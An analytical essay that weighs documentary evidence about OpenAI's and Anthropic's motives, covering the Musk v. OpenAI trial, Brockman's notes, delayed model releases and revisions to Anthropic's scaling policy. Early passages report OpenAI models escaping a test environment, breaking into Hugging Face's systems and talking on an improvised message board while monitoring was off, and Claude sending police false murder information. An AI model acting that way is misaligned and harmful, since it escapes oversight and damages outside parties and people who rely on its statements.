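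A company's account of its own conduct is most believable where it is embarrassing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain collects the most damaging details from OpenAI's disclosures. Staff had linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the software that monitors the models' reasoning was not running. OpenAI had no reason to invent these failures. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret.

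Anthropic has also made embarrassing disclosures. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* describes its disclosure that Claude sent the Philadelphia police false information about an unsolved killing. Such reports are good evidence that particular failures happened, but much weaker evidence of how many others there were.

Legal penalties make a company's promises more informative. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, and California can penalise the company for breaking it. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is stricter. It covers models OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it releases. The older framework also commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while under the newer one the company "may" seek outside input. Comparing the two shows which promises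 OpenAI was willing to make under threat of a penalty, although lawyers at any company would probably have removed some promises.

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 also carried legal risks, but these encouraged the company to list whatever might go wrong, because it could get into trouble for failing to warn investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning would be more striking in a private email, because in a prospectus it is partly an easy way to limit legal risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to everyone else, but prospectuses exist to inform investors.

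The same audience could lead a company to understate its concern for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear costs for safety. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. About five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next pretraining run.

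### What people say when they resign

People who resign over safety can be frank about a company, and some give up a lot of money to leave. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) quotes his accusation that the companies are racing towards AI that improves itself.

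The lost shares are good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but they don't show that he was right. His warning is about the direction of the industry, so it is little help in judging any one release and more relevant to motive. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. So Anthropic's best-known recent critic supports its claim that the people there take the danger seriously.

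David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI that autumn, was better placed to judge releases. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. His criticism is more credible because he had helped to run the process. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's reliance on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Outsiders would learn more from a list of launches that had bad test results, showing which were delayed, than from a general verdict on the company's culture.

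Other statements are too vague to support firm conclusions. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 without giving a specific reason. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his remark about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The remark could describe a serious breach of principle or the ordinary compromises of a growing company.

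Many former employees say nothing, sometimes because speaking out would cost them money. *OpenAI Exodus* recounts that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo gave up OpenAI shares worth 85% of his family's wealth rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI later released most former staff from such promises, but they may still owe it confidentiality. Contented employees have little reason to explain publicly why they stay. Resignation statements can therefore reveal a problem without showing how many colleagues would agree.

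### When a missing document is evidence

A missing document counts against an event only if someone would have recorded the event, kept the record and released it. Suppose investigators want to know whether executives discussed postponing a launch, and a court has ordered the company to publish its papers on the launch. If the executives did discuss it, there might be a 90% chance that somebody recorded the discussion, a 90% chance that the record survived and an 80% chance that the company released it. The chance of seeing the record would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. Investigators who began with even odds and found nothing should lower the probability of a discussion to about 26%.

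If the record could become public only through a leak, the last figure might be 5% instead of 80%. The chance of seeing it would then be 4%, and finding nothing would lower the probability from 50% to about 49%. Most private decisions at AI companies are closer to this case. Outsiders learned of the Safety and Security Committee's two formal delays because Kolter testified about them. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier silence that the committee never delayed a model would have been wrong.

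Records also disappear by accident, and such gaps are not a sign of concealment. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had been communicating on an improvised message board, and OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt a service the models had crashed.

A document that people chose not to write is harder to interpret. Tech Brew notes that the independent inquiry into the allegations behind Altman's dismissal produced no written report. An inquiry of that importance would normally end in one, so somebody probably preferred not to have one. The findings may have been damaging, but lawyers might also have advised against a report that cleared Altman, since opponents in later lawsuits could have searched it for useful details.

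### Why OpenAI's record is fuller

Far more private material has come out about OpenAI than about Anthropic. One of OpenAI's founders sued it, its board dismissed its chief executive, and several of its former leaders started rival companies. Even the longest known set of Amodei's private notes is about OpenAI.

Anthropic avoided one trial by settling with authors whose books it had pirated. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge approved the $1.5 billion agreement. Some internal documents had already become public. A 2025 ruling quoted chief executive Dario Amodei's description of licensing books as a "legal/practice/business slog", and WIRED obtained a message in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states despite his misgivings. These documents show how Amodei weighed principle against business, but they don't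 concern model releases. There is no public record of Anthropic's release decisions comparable to the testimony about OpenAI's.

A judgment based only on the number of embarrassing documents will therefore favour Anthropic. If two equally careless labs each have ten embarrassing memos, and a lawsuit exposes all ten at one lab and none at the other, the difference reflects the lawsuit, not the labs' conduct. The search-bias factor ω can allow for one-sided selection among released documents, but it can't reveal what unreleased documents contain.

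The imbalance can also hurt Anthropic. If its executives have privately given up revenue to make a model safer, the best evidence is in the same closed files. The motive counterfactual depends heavily on private evidence, so it is currently harder to assess for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

It is fairer to compare documents that both companies produced for the same purpose, such as their frameworks under California law. There may soon be another pair to compare, since OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner and would then need its own prospectus.

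### The records that would help most

Dated minutes of release decisions would be the most useful addition. They should list the options executives considered, including a launch on the original date, and the reasons for rejecting each one. They should also record whether the product, the chips and the legal work were ready.

OpenAI could begin with the two delays that Kolter mentioned. Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose when and how the committee used its powers, and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic could publish the discussions from autumn 2026 that led it to postpone pretraining.

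Routine records would also help, because the people who keep them seldom have an audience in mind. A log of which teams used which chips could settle how much computing power OpenAI's safety team received.

If a company chose which minutes to publish, readers would again see only what it had selected. It could instead give the minutes of every meeting to an outside auditor the same day, for publication after perhaps three years. Executives might respond by keeping blander minutes, so the auditor would also need the messages and test reports from the same weeks.

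## What do OpenAI's 2017 records show about its turn to profit?

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in December 2015. In March 2019 they announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, and then moved all the staff and nearly all the intellectual property into it. This decision has left a fuller public record than any other at an AI lab, because Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave about $38 million, sued over it. A catalogue of the trial exhibits on Hugging Face includes emails, text messages, contracts and 56 paragraphs of facts that both sides accepted. The amount of evidence makes this a good case for testing whether process tracing can recover a lab's motives from its documents.

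### From the first talks to the verdict

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces a judge's account of the events, most of it undisputed, and OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever told fellow co-founders Musk and Greg Brockman that OpenAI should grow from 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected hardware spending to rise exponentially and thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might require up to $10 billion of hardware. According to a message Brockman sent the next day, Musk had said that a non-profit might no longer be the right form, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

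The founders then negotiated over what they called a "B-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk wanted more than half the shares, the job of chief executive and initial control of the company. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman objected that these terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Nine minutes later Musk called off the deal and said he would give no more money until they committed to the non-profit. Sam Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and kept in touch with OpenAI for him.

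Brockman wrote his most disputed private notes on 6 November 2017. Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. That August, Altman sent Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP, and Musk did not reply. OpenAI announced the new company on 11 March 2019, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it.

Musk sued in August 2024. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in an order that quoted the notes. Within days more of the notes had emerged in unsealed filings, along with Brockman's sworn testimony about them (Swift, 2026, *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*). On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

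### What each explanation predicts

At least three explanations fit the bare fact that OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and all of them could be partly true.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The mission needed capital | Cost forecasts older than the quarrel; efforts to raise donations; a non-profit acceptable if it had enough money | The founders turn down ample donations that have no strings attached |
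| The founders wanted wealth and control | Private interest in shares; large stakes for the founders; a for-profit preferred even to a well-funded non-profit | The founders pass up a richer option that was open to them |
| The founders wanted independence from Musk | Refusal of any structure he would control; less interest in a for-profit once he had gone | The founders accept his control, or the plans continue unchanged after he leaves |

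The explanations also affect one another. Musk told Brockman that he was giving 70% of OpenAI's cash donations, so anyone who wanted to be free of him needed another source of money.

The capital explanation passes its hoop test, which a hypothesis must pass to survive. Sutskever made his forecast ten weeks before the quarrel over control peaked, so he did not invent it as an excuse. Musk agreed with it. In December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, he told the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". This is strong evidence because Musk later had the most reason to deny it. But the need was mostly in the future. Sutskever thought the equipment for the larger GPU cluster would cost at most $12 million.

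The independence explanation fits the events of 2017 well and later events poorly. Sutskever and Brockman refused a for-profit under Musk, and they didn't want to join Tesla, his car company, which he proposed next. They explained in a 2017 email that nobody should be able to become an AGI dictator. Altman gave a similar reason in court, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The email is better evidence, because Sutskever and Brockman still hoped to keep Musk as a partner and risked offending him. But the plans continued after Musk left, and by March 2018 Altman was describing a new commercial venture to Microsoft. OpenAI launched its for-profit a year after Musk had gone, so a wish to escape him can't have been the only reason for it.

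Most of the evidence about wealth comes from Brockman's notes.

### Two readings of Brockman's notes

Musk's lawyers quoted short passages from the notes in a court filing. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer versions and accused him of cherry-picking. OpenAI was selective too. Its post marks a cut in the middle of one excerpt and leaves out the line about $1 billion, which is among the most embarrassing. For each passage, the table gives the reading that most favours each side.

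| Passage | Reading that favours Musk | Reading that favours OpenAI | Test it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call with Musk, September 2017: "essentially philanthropic endeavor" | Musk insisted that OpenAI remain a charity | He was asking how to turn the non-profit into a company | Hoop test, which the claim that Musk opposed any for-profit fails |
| August or September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" | Brockman wanted a for-profit in order to get rich | Wealth was a secondary motive | Smoking gun for wealth as a motive; straw in the wind for wealth as the main one |
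| 6 November: "we truly want the b-corp" | The founders had a secret plan | Musk's side knew of the preference, and a non-profit was still acceptable | Smoking gun for the preference, but no test of the reason for it |
| 6 November: "then it was a lie" | Brockman knew that his assurances were false | He was explaining why he should not make a promise | Straw in the wind for deceit |
| 6 November: Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest" | Brockman admitted concealing the plan | He was imagining a future quarrel | Close to a smoking gun for concealment |
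| 6 November: "we want him out" | The founders meant to push Musk aside | They considered it and let him stay | Smoking gun for independence as a motive |
| 6 November: "pretty morally bankrupt" | Brockman knew that the later conversion was wrong | His conscience stopped him from forcing Musk out | Straw in the wind for either side |

The longer version of the call changes the meaning of the first passage. Musk's filing presented him as insisting that OpenAI stay philanthropic. In the full sentence, Musk wonders how to "transition from non-profit to something" that is philanthropic and also a B-corp or an ordinary company. He had a B-corp registered that month. The full sentence supports only the narrower claim that he wanted any new company to keep a charitable purpose.

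The date of Brockman's $1 billion line affects what it can prove. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported that Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, which would make the assurance look false. The judge dated the entry to September 2017. But Local News Matters, reporting from the courtroom, put it in August, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dated it to 21 August, with the year misprinted as 2018. The entry's wording favours August, because Brockman was weighing what he would lose by "accepting Elon's terms", which Musk withdrew on 20 September, before the assurances that the judge lists. If Brockman wrote the entry before giving those assurances, it is evidence of what he wanted but not that he lied about it.

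Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reports that Brockman admitted under oath that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive that "definitely mattered" to him. At the trial he explained that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. By then his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, which he had not. The question was effective in court, but the size of his stake in 2026 is poor evidence of his motive in 2017, when nobody could have known what it would be worth.

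A less famous document, the email of 20 September, shows the hope of wealth affecting a decision. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in it that "the idea of financial return" had been driving their choices. They had not challenged Musk's demand for control because they thought their own shares were good enough. So for a time, the hope of wealth made them more willing to give up independence. In the $1 billion entry, both wealth and independence gave Brockman reason to oppose Musk's terms, which he thought would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

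A few days after 6 November, Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He may again have been writing about personal wealth, or he may have meant OpenAI's income, since Zilis had just asked him how a non-profit could ever raise "the billions".

Brockman's remark about a lie is weaker evidence than a short quotation makes it seem. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He then drafted something more careful to tell Musk, that they had concerns and wanted to see how much they could raise. According to Brockman's own record, they told Musk that they wanted more results and more fundraising within the non-profit, which is close to the careful draft. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) reproduces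 a page on which the judge shortened the remark to say the promise "would be 'a lie'", leaving out the condition. The judge had quoted the remark in full earlier in the order.

OpenAI goes too far the other way when it states that no one ever lied to Musk and treats the matter as closed. People can also mislead by leaving something out. Brockman expected that if he and his colleagues turned OpenAI into a for-profit without Musk, Musk would "correctly" say they had hidden their wish to do so. OpenAI answers that Musk and his staff already knew of that wish. Zilis's messages to Musk that autumn could confirm or refute this better than anything in Brockman's notes.

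Even proof of concealment would reveal little about why the founders wanted a for-profit, because they would have had reason to keep a large donor happy whether they needed billions for their mission or wanted billions for themselves.

### A for-profit, a rich non-profit or a fresh start

One passage in the longer excerpts bears directly on motive. On 6 November, Brockman ranked the ways forward. His first choice was a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure", his second was a non-profit "w/ lots of funding", and his third was "us quitting and doing our own thing".

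A non-profit with plenty of money ranked second to a for-profit, so a shortage of capital was not the only reason to want a for-profit. Another reason may have been shares for the founders. It could also have been pay for everyone else, since Brockman told Musk nearly three months later that OpenAI was losing recruits almost entirely over pay.

The list also counts against the view that the founders cared mainly about getting rich, since people who did would probably have ranked a company of their own above any non-profit. This inference is weaker, because starting again without OpenAI's staff and reputation would have been risky, and they may have ranked that option last for that reason alone. The phrase about control fits the independence explanation, but it does not show whether they objected to Musk in particular or wanted control for themselves.

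### Would enough donations have kept OpenAI a non-profit?

OpenAI's founders considered a well-funded non-profit at the time and wrote the idea down, so it qualifies as a counterfactual under even the strictest rule historians use. But the counterfactual has to specify how much funding the non-profit would have had, and the records contain several figures.

Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter. If that was 70% of cash donations, they totaled about $29 million a year, roughly a fifth of Brockman's maximum. The founders spoke of $10 billion for the long run. Musk warned that donors who heard that figure would "run to the hills", and he complained that Bill Gates had not even visited the office.

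Musk pledged $1 billion in donations when OpenAI began, according to a pleading by OpenAI (2025), and that amount falls between these sums. Suppose donors had promised this amount at the start of 2018 and that OpenAI spent $150 million that year.

| If spending after 2018 | $1 billion would last until about |
|---|---|
| stayed the same | August 2024 |
| doubled every year | the end of 2020 |
| tripled every year | April 2020 |

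Sutskever expected exponential growth, so the lower rows are more realistic.

The counterfactual also depends on who gives the money. In October 2017, by OpenAI's account, Musk asked for two more board seats, a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. The two never accepted. A billion dollars from Musk would probably have come with similar conditions, so it is hard to construct a consistent history in which he pays and the founders stay content. The money would have had to come from other donors, who may have existed for the smaller sum. In January 2018 Brockman reported an "appetite for donations" among the people he had been approaching, but a "very large appetite for investments".

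One email counts against the idea that slightly larger donations would have affected OpenAI's turn to profit. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". Three months later OpenAI announced the for-profit. Altman may have been counting on money from the planned company's investors. If he wasn't, the founders changed the structure well before the money would have run out, and another $100 million in donations would hardly have delayed them.

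A pledge of around $1 billion from someone other than Musk would probably have kept OpenAI a non-profit beyond March 2019. Brockman and Sutskever found that option acceptable, and they would have had no urgent reason to begin what Brockman expected to be "a very nasty fight". This forecast holds until about the end of 2020. After that, computing costs would have exhausted the pledge, rivals could still have offered researchers shares, and a B-corp would still have been Brockman's first choice, so the plan for a for-profit could have returned. Donors would have had to give $13 billion, with no financial return, to match what Microsoft had agreed to invest by January 2023.

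### What the court decided

The jury heard three weeks of evidence and deliberated for less than two hours. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors answered only the first question on their form, finding that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Musk maintained that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed to earlier events, the end of his direct donations in 2017 and the creation of the for-profit in 2019. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported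 the jury's finding.

The verdict therefore concerns when Musk could have sued. The court never ruled on whether the founders broke a promise, and the jury's question had even less to do with why they wanted a for-profit. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters that the decision was substantive and that the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who planned to appeal, replied correctly that there was no finding on the charitable trust.

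The January order is not a finding in Musk's favour either, because a judge who is asked to end a case before trial must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that wants to continue. Gonzalez Rogers wrote only that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. Earlier, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, she called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

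### Why so many documents did not bring agreement

The records show that OpenAI's founders, including Musk, expected to need far more money than donors were giving, and that all of them considered a for-profit in 2017. Brockman wanted to be rich, and by November he and Sutskever wanted Musk out. This is good evidence that the need for capital was real and that the mission was not the only reason for the change.

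The records don't show how much each motive mattered. The change may have been overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was strong enough to produce it alone. If nobody at OpenAI had cared about money, the cost of computing might still have forced it to create a for-profit by 2019 or soon after. If donors had paid for the computing, the desire for shares might have led it to create one a few years later. Brockman's notes show that both motives were present, but he never had to choose between them because no donor offered enough money.

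Both sides could also be right, because they were arguing about different questions. Musk's case was about whether Altman and Brockman deceived a donor, and OpenAI's reply was largely about whether it needed the money. The legal question was narrower still. Sam Brunson, a professor of non-profit law, said in *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) that without an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary, it is "hard to see how he was defrauded".

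Savitt told The American Lawyer (2026) that Musk was the only witness to testify that Altman and Brockman had made him false promises in 2017 and 2018. This carries limited weight because few people could know what the founders promised one another, and two of those few were the defendants. Having more documents also helped less than one might expect, because a longer record gave each side more sentences to choose from.

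A more basic problem is that Brockman wrote the notes 16 months before OpenAI announced the for-profit, and they record one founder's thoughts on a few days. Altman, who ran the later fundraising, described his own preferences that November as "weakly held". The notes can't explain the choices OpenAI made after Musk left, such as the limit on profits. OpenAI told the public in 2019 that investors and employees would receive a "capped return", but it set the cap above $250 billion, and only profits above the cap would go to the non-profit. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported that when Savitt asked Musk whether a capped for-profit broke their agreement, he answered, "It depends on how high the cap is".

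Papers from the months when OpenAI set that cap would be better evidence of motive than the diary. They would support the capital explanation if they showed that investors refused to put in money under a lower cap, and the wealth explanation if they showed that investors would have accepted one but the founders raised it to increase the value of their own shares.

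## Can dated decisions show that safety concerns changed a lab's conduct?

Brockman's notes were not enough to separate his motives, because in 2017 both the mission and his hope of wealth favoured a for-profit company. A decision is more informative when safety and profit conflict, because the lab must then give something up. Political scientists call such a sacrifice a costly signal. Any lab can say that safety comes first, but one that doesn't mean it will seldom give up much to prove it.

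A delay is evidence that executives cared about safety only if they expected it to cost more than it would bring back through a better reputation, easier recruitment, fewer resignations or less trouble with regulators. If they expected a $300 million delay to bring back $400 million, even executives who cared nothing about danger would choose it. If they expected it to bring back $100 million, only executives willing to pay at least $200 million purely to reduce danger would.

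Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But his "race to the top" strategy also relies on responsible conduct attracting recruits, and sometimes customers and good press. The better that strategy works, the larger R is, and the less we can infer about Anthropic's motives from its caution.

Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the delay of November 2026, but the rise reveals little about the decision, which depended on what executives expected at the time. It does make the next delay weaker evidence of safety concerns, since executives now know that investors may reward one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists this kind of drift in a signal's meaning among the problems with signals of good intent, along with how easily a company can fake them.

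In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals by how the sender incurs the cost. A public promise ties the sender's hands, because breaking it is embarrassing. The sender incurs sunk costs at the outset and instalment costs later, and can't recover either. Reducible costs also come early, but the sender can earn them back. The cost of a safety filter is reducible if the filter later wins over cautious business customers, so the filter is weaker evidence of concern than a delayed launch, because the company can't recover the lost time.

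When executives give up money, we can infer that they wanted something else more, but not what it was. To identify it, we still need their reasons, preferably ones they gave in private before the decision.

### The Claude that stayed private in 2022

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. It launched Claude in March 2023, as NDTV notes, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT came out.

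The company's public explanations date from after ChatGPT's success. The fullest is from February 2026, when Amodei said on a podcast that an early release might have started an arms race and left Anthropic too little time. Tech Newsday quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

There is good reason to believe him. Anthropic was a young company that needed investors, and a popular product would have attracted them. The race he says he feared did begin once a rival launched. CSET's report classed the delay as an "instalment cost" because Anthropic could not recover the ground it lost while it waited. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no commercial reason to praise a competitor.

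The weak point in this evidence is that we don't know how much Anthropic expected to lose by holding back Claude in mid-2022. The lost lead looks enormous now because ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history, but few people foresaw that at the time, and OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a research preview. Amodei's description of the decision as "very commercially expensive" reflects how things turned out. If he and his colleagues thought they were giving up a modest product, the decision shows only that they were willing to make a modest sacrifice.

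Another explanation is that Claude wasn't ready for the public in August. The 15 weeks between ChatGPT's launch and Claude's help test this. The race had begun, so fear of starting one no longer justified waiting, and everyone could see what a chatbot was worth. If Claude had been ready in August, Anthropic could have launched it in December. Perhaps Anthropic spent the extra months on safety work even though it could now see what it was giving up by waiting, which would be good evidence of concern. Or perhaps it still had to build a product and find enough chips to run it. In that case, even if Anthropic had started hurrying in mid-August, it would have needed about 15 weeks, and Claude would have come out at the end of November, within days of ChatGPT.

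Some people who spoke with Anthropic's leaders in those years recall a general policy of keeping the best models private and releasing only what competitors could already match. Such a policy would support Amodei's account, because it would give a reason for holding back that doesn't depend on knowing how successful chatbots would become. But a written statement of the policy from 2022 would be much better evidence than these recollections.

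The claim that Anthropic held Claude back passes a hoop test, because the model existed before ChatGPT's release. Amodei's later account is only straw-in-the-wind evidence. Fear of a race was probably one reason for waiting, but the record doesn't show that Anthropic would have launched much sooner without it. Some people suspect that OpenAI's staff heard about Claude and hurried ChatGPT out as a result. If so, the restraint failed to prevent the race, but that doesn't make it less sincere.

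### Claude Mythos, four years later

The restricted release of Claude Mythos left better evidence. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model, which it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, published by the University of Maryland, recounts that the model was so good at hacking that Anthropic judged a broad release irresponsible. Through Project Glasswing, the company instead gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers had similar models. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public* that Fable 5's safeguards block questions about cybersecurity and biology.

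This time Anthropic gave its reason on the day of the decision, and the public model, Fable 5, differed from the restricted one, Mythos, as you would expect from that reason. A chip shortage might explain why few customers got Mythos at first, since large models are expensive to run, but it can't explain why Fable 5 refuses questions about hacking.

Fear of legal trouble can explain both. A company that sold a powerful hacking tool to everyone could expect lawsuits and angry governments once criminals used it. Publicity is another possible motive, because announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is effective advertising.

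Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was also holding back a model. This suggests that a purely commercial Anthropic might have restricted Mythos too. But OpenAI acted four months after Anthropic had shown that a lab could withhold such a model and stay in business. By then, the government was also setting up a review process for both companies. OpenAI's choice may therefore reflect Anthropic's example as well as its own interests.

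Danger was clearly a reason for restricting Mythos, and the published report is close to smoking-gun evidence of that. A lab worried only about lawsuits would probably have restricted it too, but perhaps for a shorter time or with looser safeguards.

### Eight revisions of one policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The original policy promised that if a model became dangerous in a specified way, Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the most demanding consequence, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" whenever safeguards fell behind.

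The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It leaves out version 3.3 (May 2026), which mainly redefined a threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

| Version | What Anthropic weakened | What it strengthened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; one threshold for autonomous models no longer triggers stricter safeguards | A new threshold for models that speed up AI research; a duty to argue that a model is well below each threshold | After it had missed a three-month deadline by three days |
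| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | More thresholds for weapons and AI research | About seven weeks before Claude Opus 4, the first model to need "level 3" safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases | Six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos |
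| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing major | A clearer right to pause voluntarily; more power for the trust that helps oversee the company | Five days before the Mythos announcement, and three weeks after it |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see complete risk reports | A duty to disclose that it has cut material from a public report | A week before the date by which outside reviewers think a model may have crossed that threshold |

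A sceptic would say that Anthropic loosens its promises shortly before they would restrict a model. The timing fits this explanation, especially in May 2025, but it also fits the explanation that Anthropic learns from experience, because people examine a rule most closely when they are about to apply it. Anthropic said it had excluded sophisticated insiders because few employees could steal a model and the main danger at that level came from outside users. A security review from April 2025 showing that the company couldn't meet the old standard in time would be a smoking gun for the sceptic.

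A company that revises its rules only because it has learned more should tighten them about as often as it loosens them. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic added thresholds that could have restricted later models. In 2026, it mostly added reports and reviews, and the main commitment it dropped was its promise to stop.

The early policy also changed what Anthropic did at least once. By the company's account, it had to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on level 3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure its model was dangerous enough to need them. A company that wanted only to look safe could have decided that the model didn't need them. Still, cautious customers may value such filters, which would offset part of the cost.

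The February 2026 revision matters most. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, a study by the research institute RAND had found that protecting a model from the most capable governments was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have redefined the strictest levels to make them easy to meet, but said that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

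Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But it also says that "this situation has not yet arisen", so the company dropped its promise because of a forecast about its rivals.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A sceptic will say that Anthropic dropped the promise just as keeping it became expensive. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite replies that they had been pushing for the change for about a year. If so, the idea was older than Opus 4.6, but someone planning for profit could also have foreseen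 the expense a year ahead.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. A critic replies in the comments that Anthropic's employees had never described the promise as conditional on other companies. The post's author partly concedes this, accepting that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the commitment broken.

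By breaking a promise of this kind, Anthropic gave weaker evidence about its motives than it would have by keeping it. Suppose 90% of purely commercial labs would drop the promise when it became expensive, and half of sincerely worried labs would too, because they think pausing alone would only help careless rivals. Dropping it then favours the commercial explanation by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. Keeping it would have favoured sincere concern by 0.5 to 0.1, or 5 to 1.

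Later events are just as hard to interpret. In July Anthropic specified that the research threshold would be crossed only if AI progress was speeding up overall. On 10 November it told investors that it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had examined the company's unpublished figures. By these figures, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

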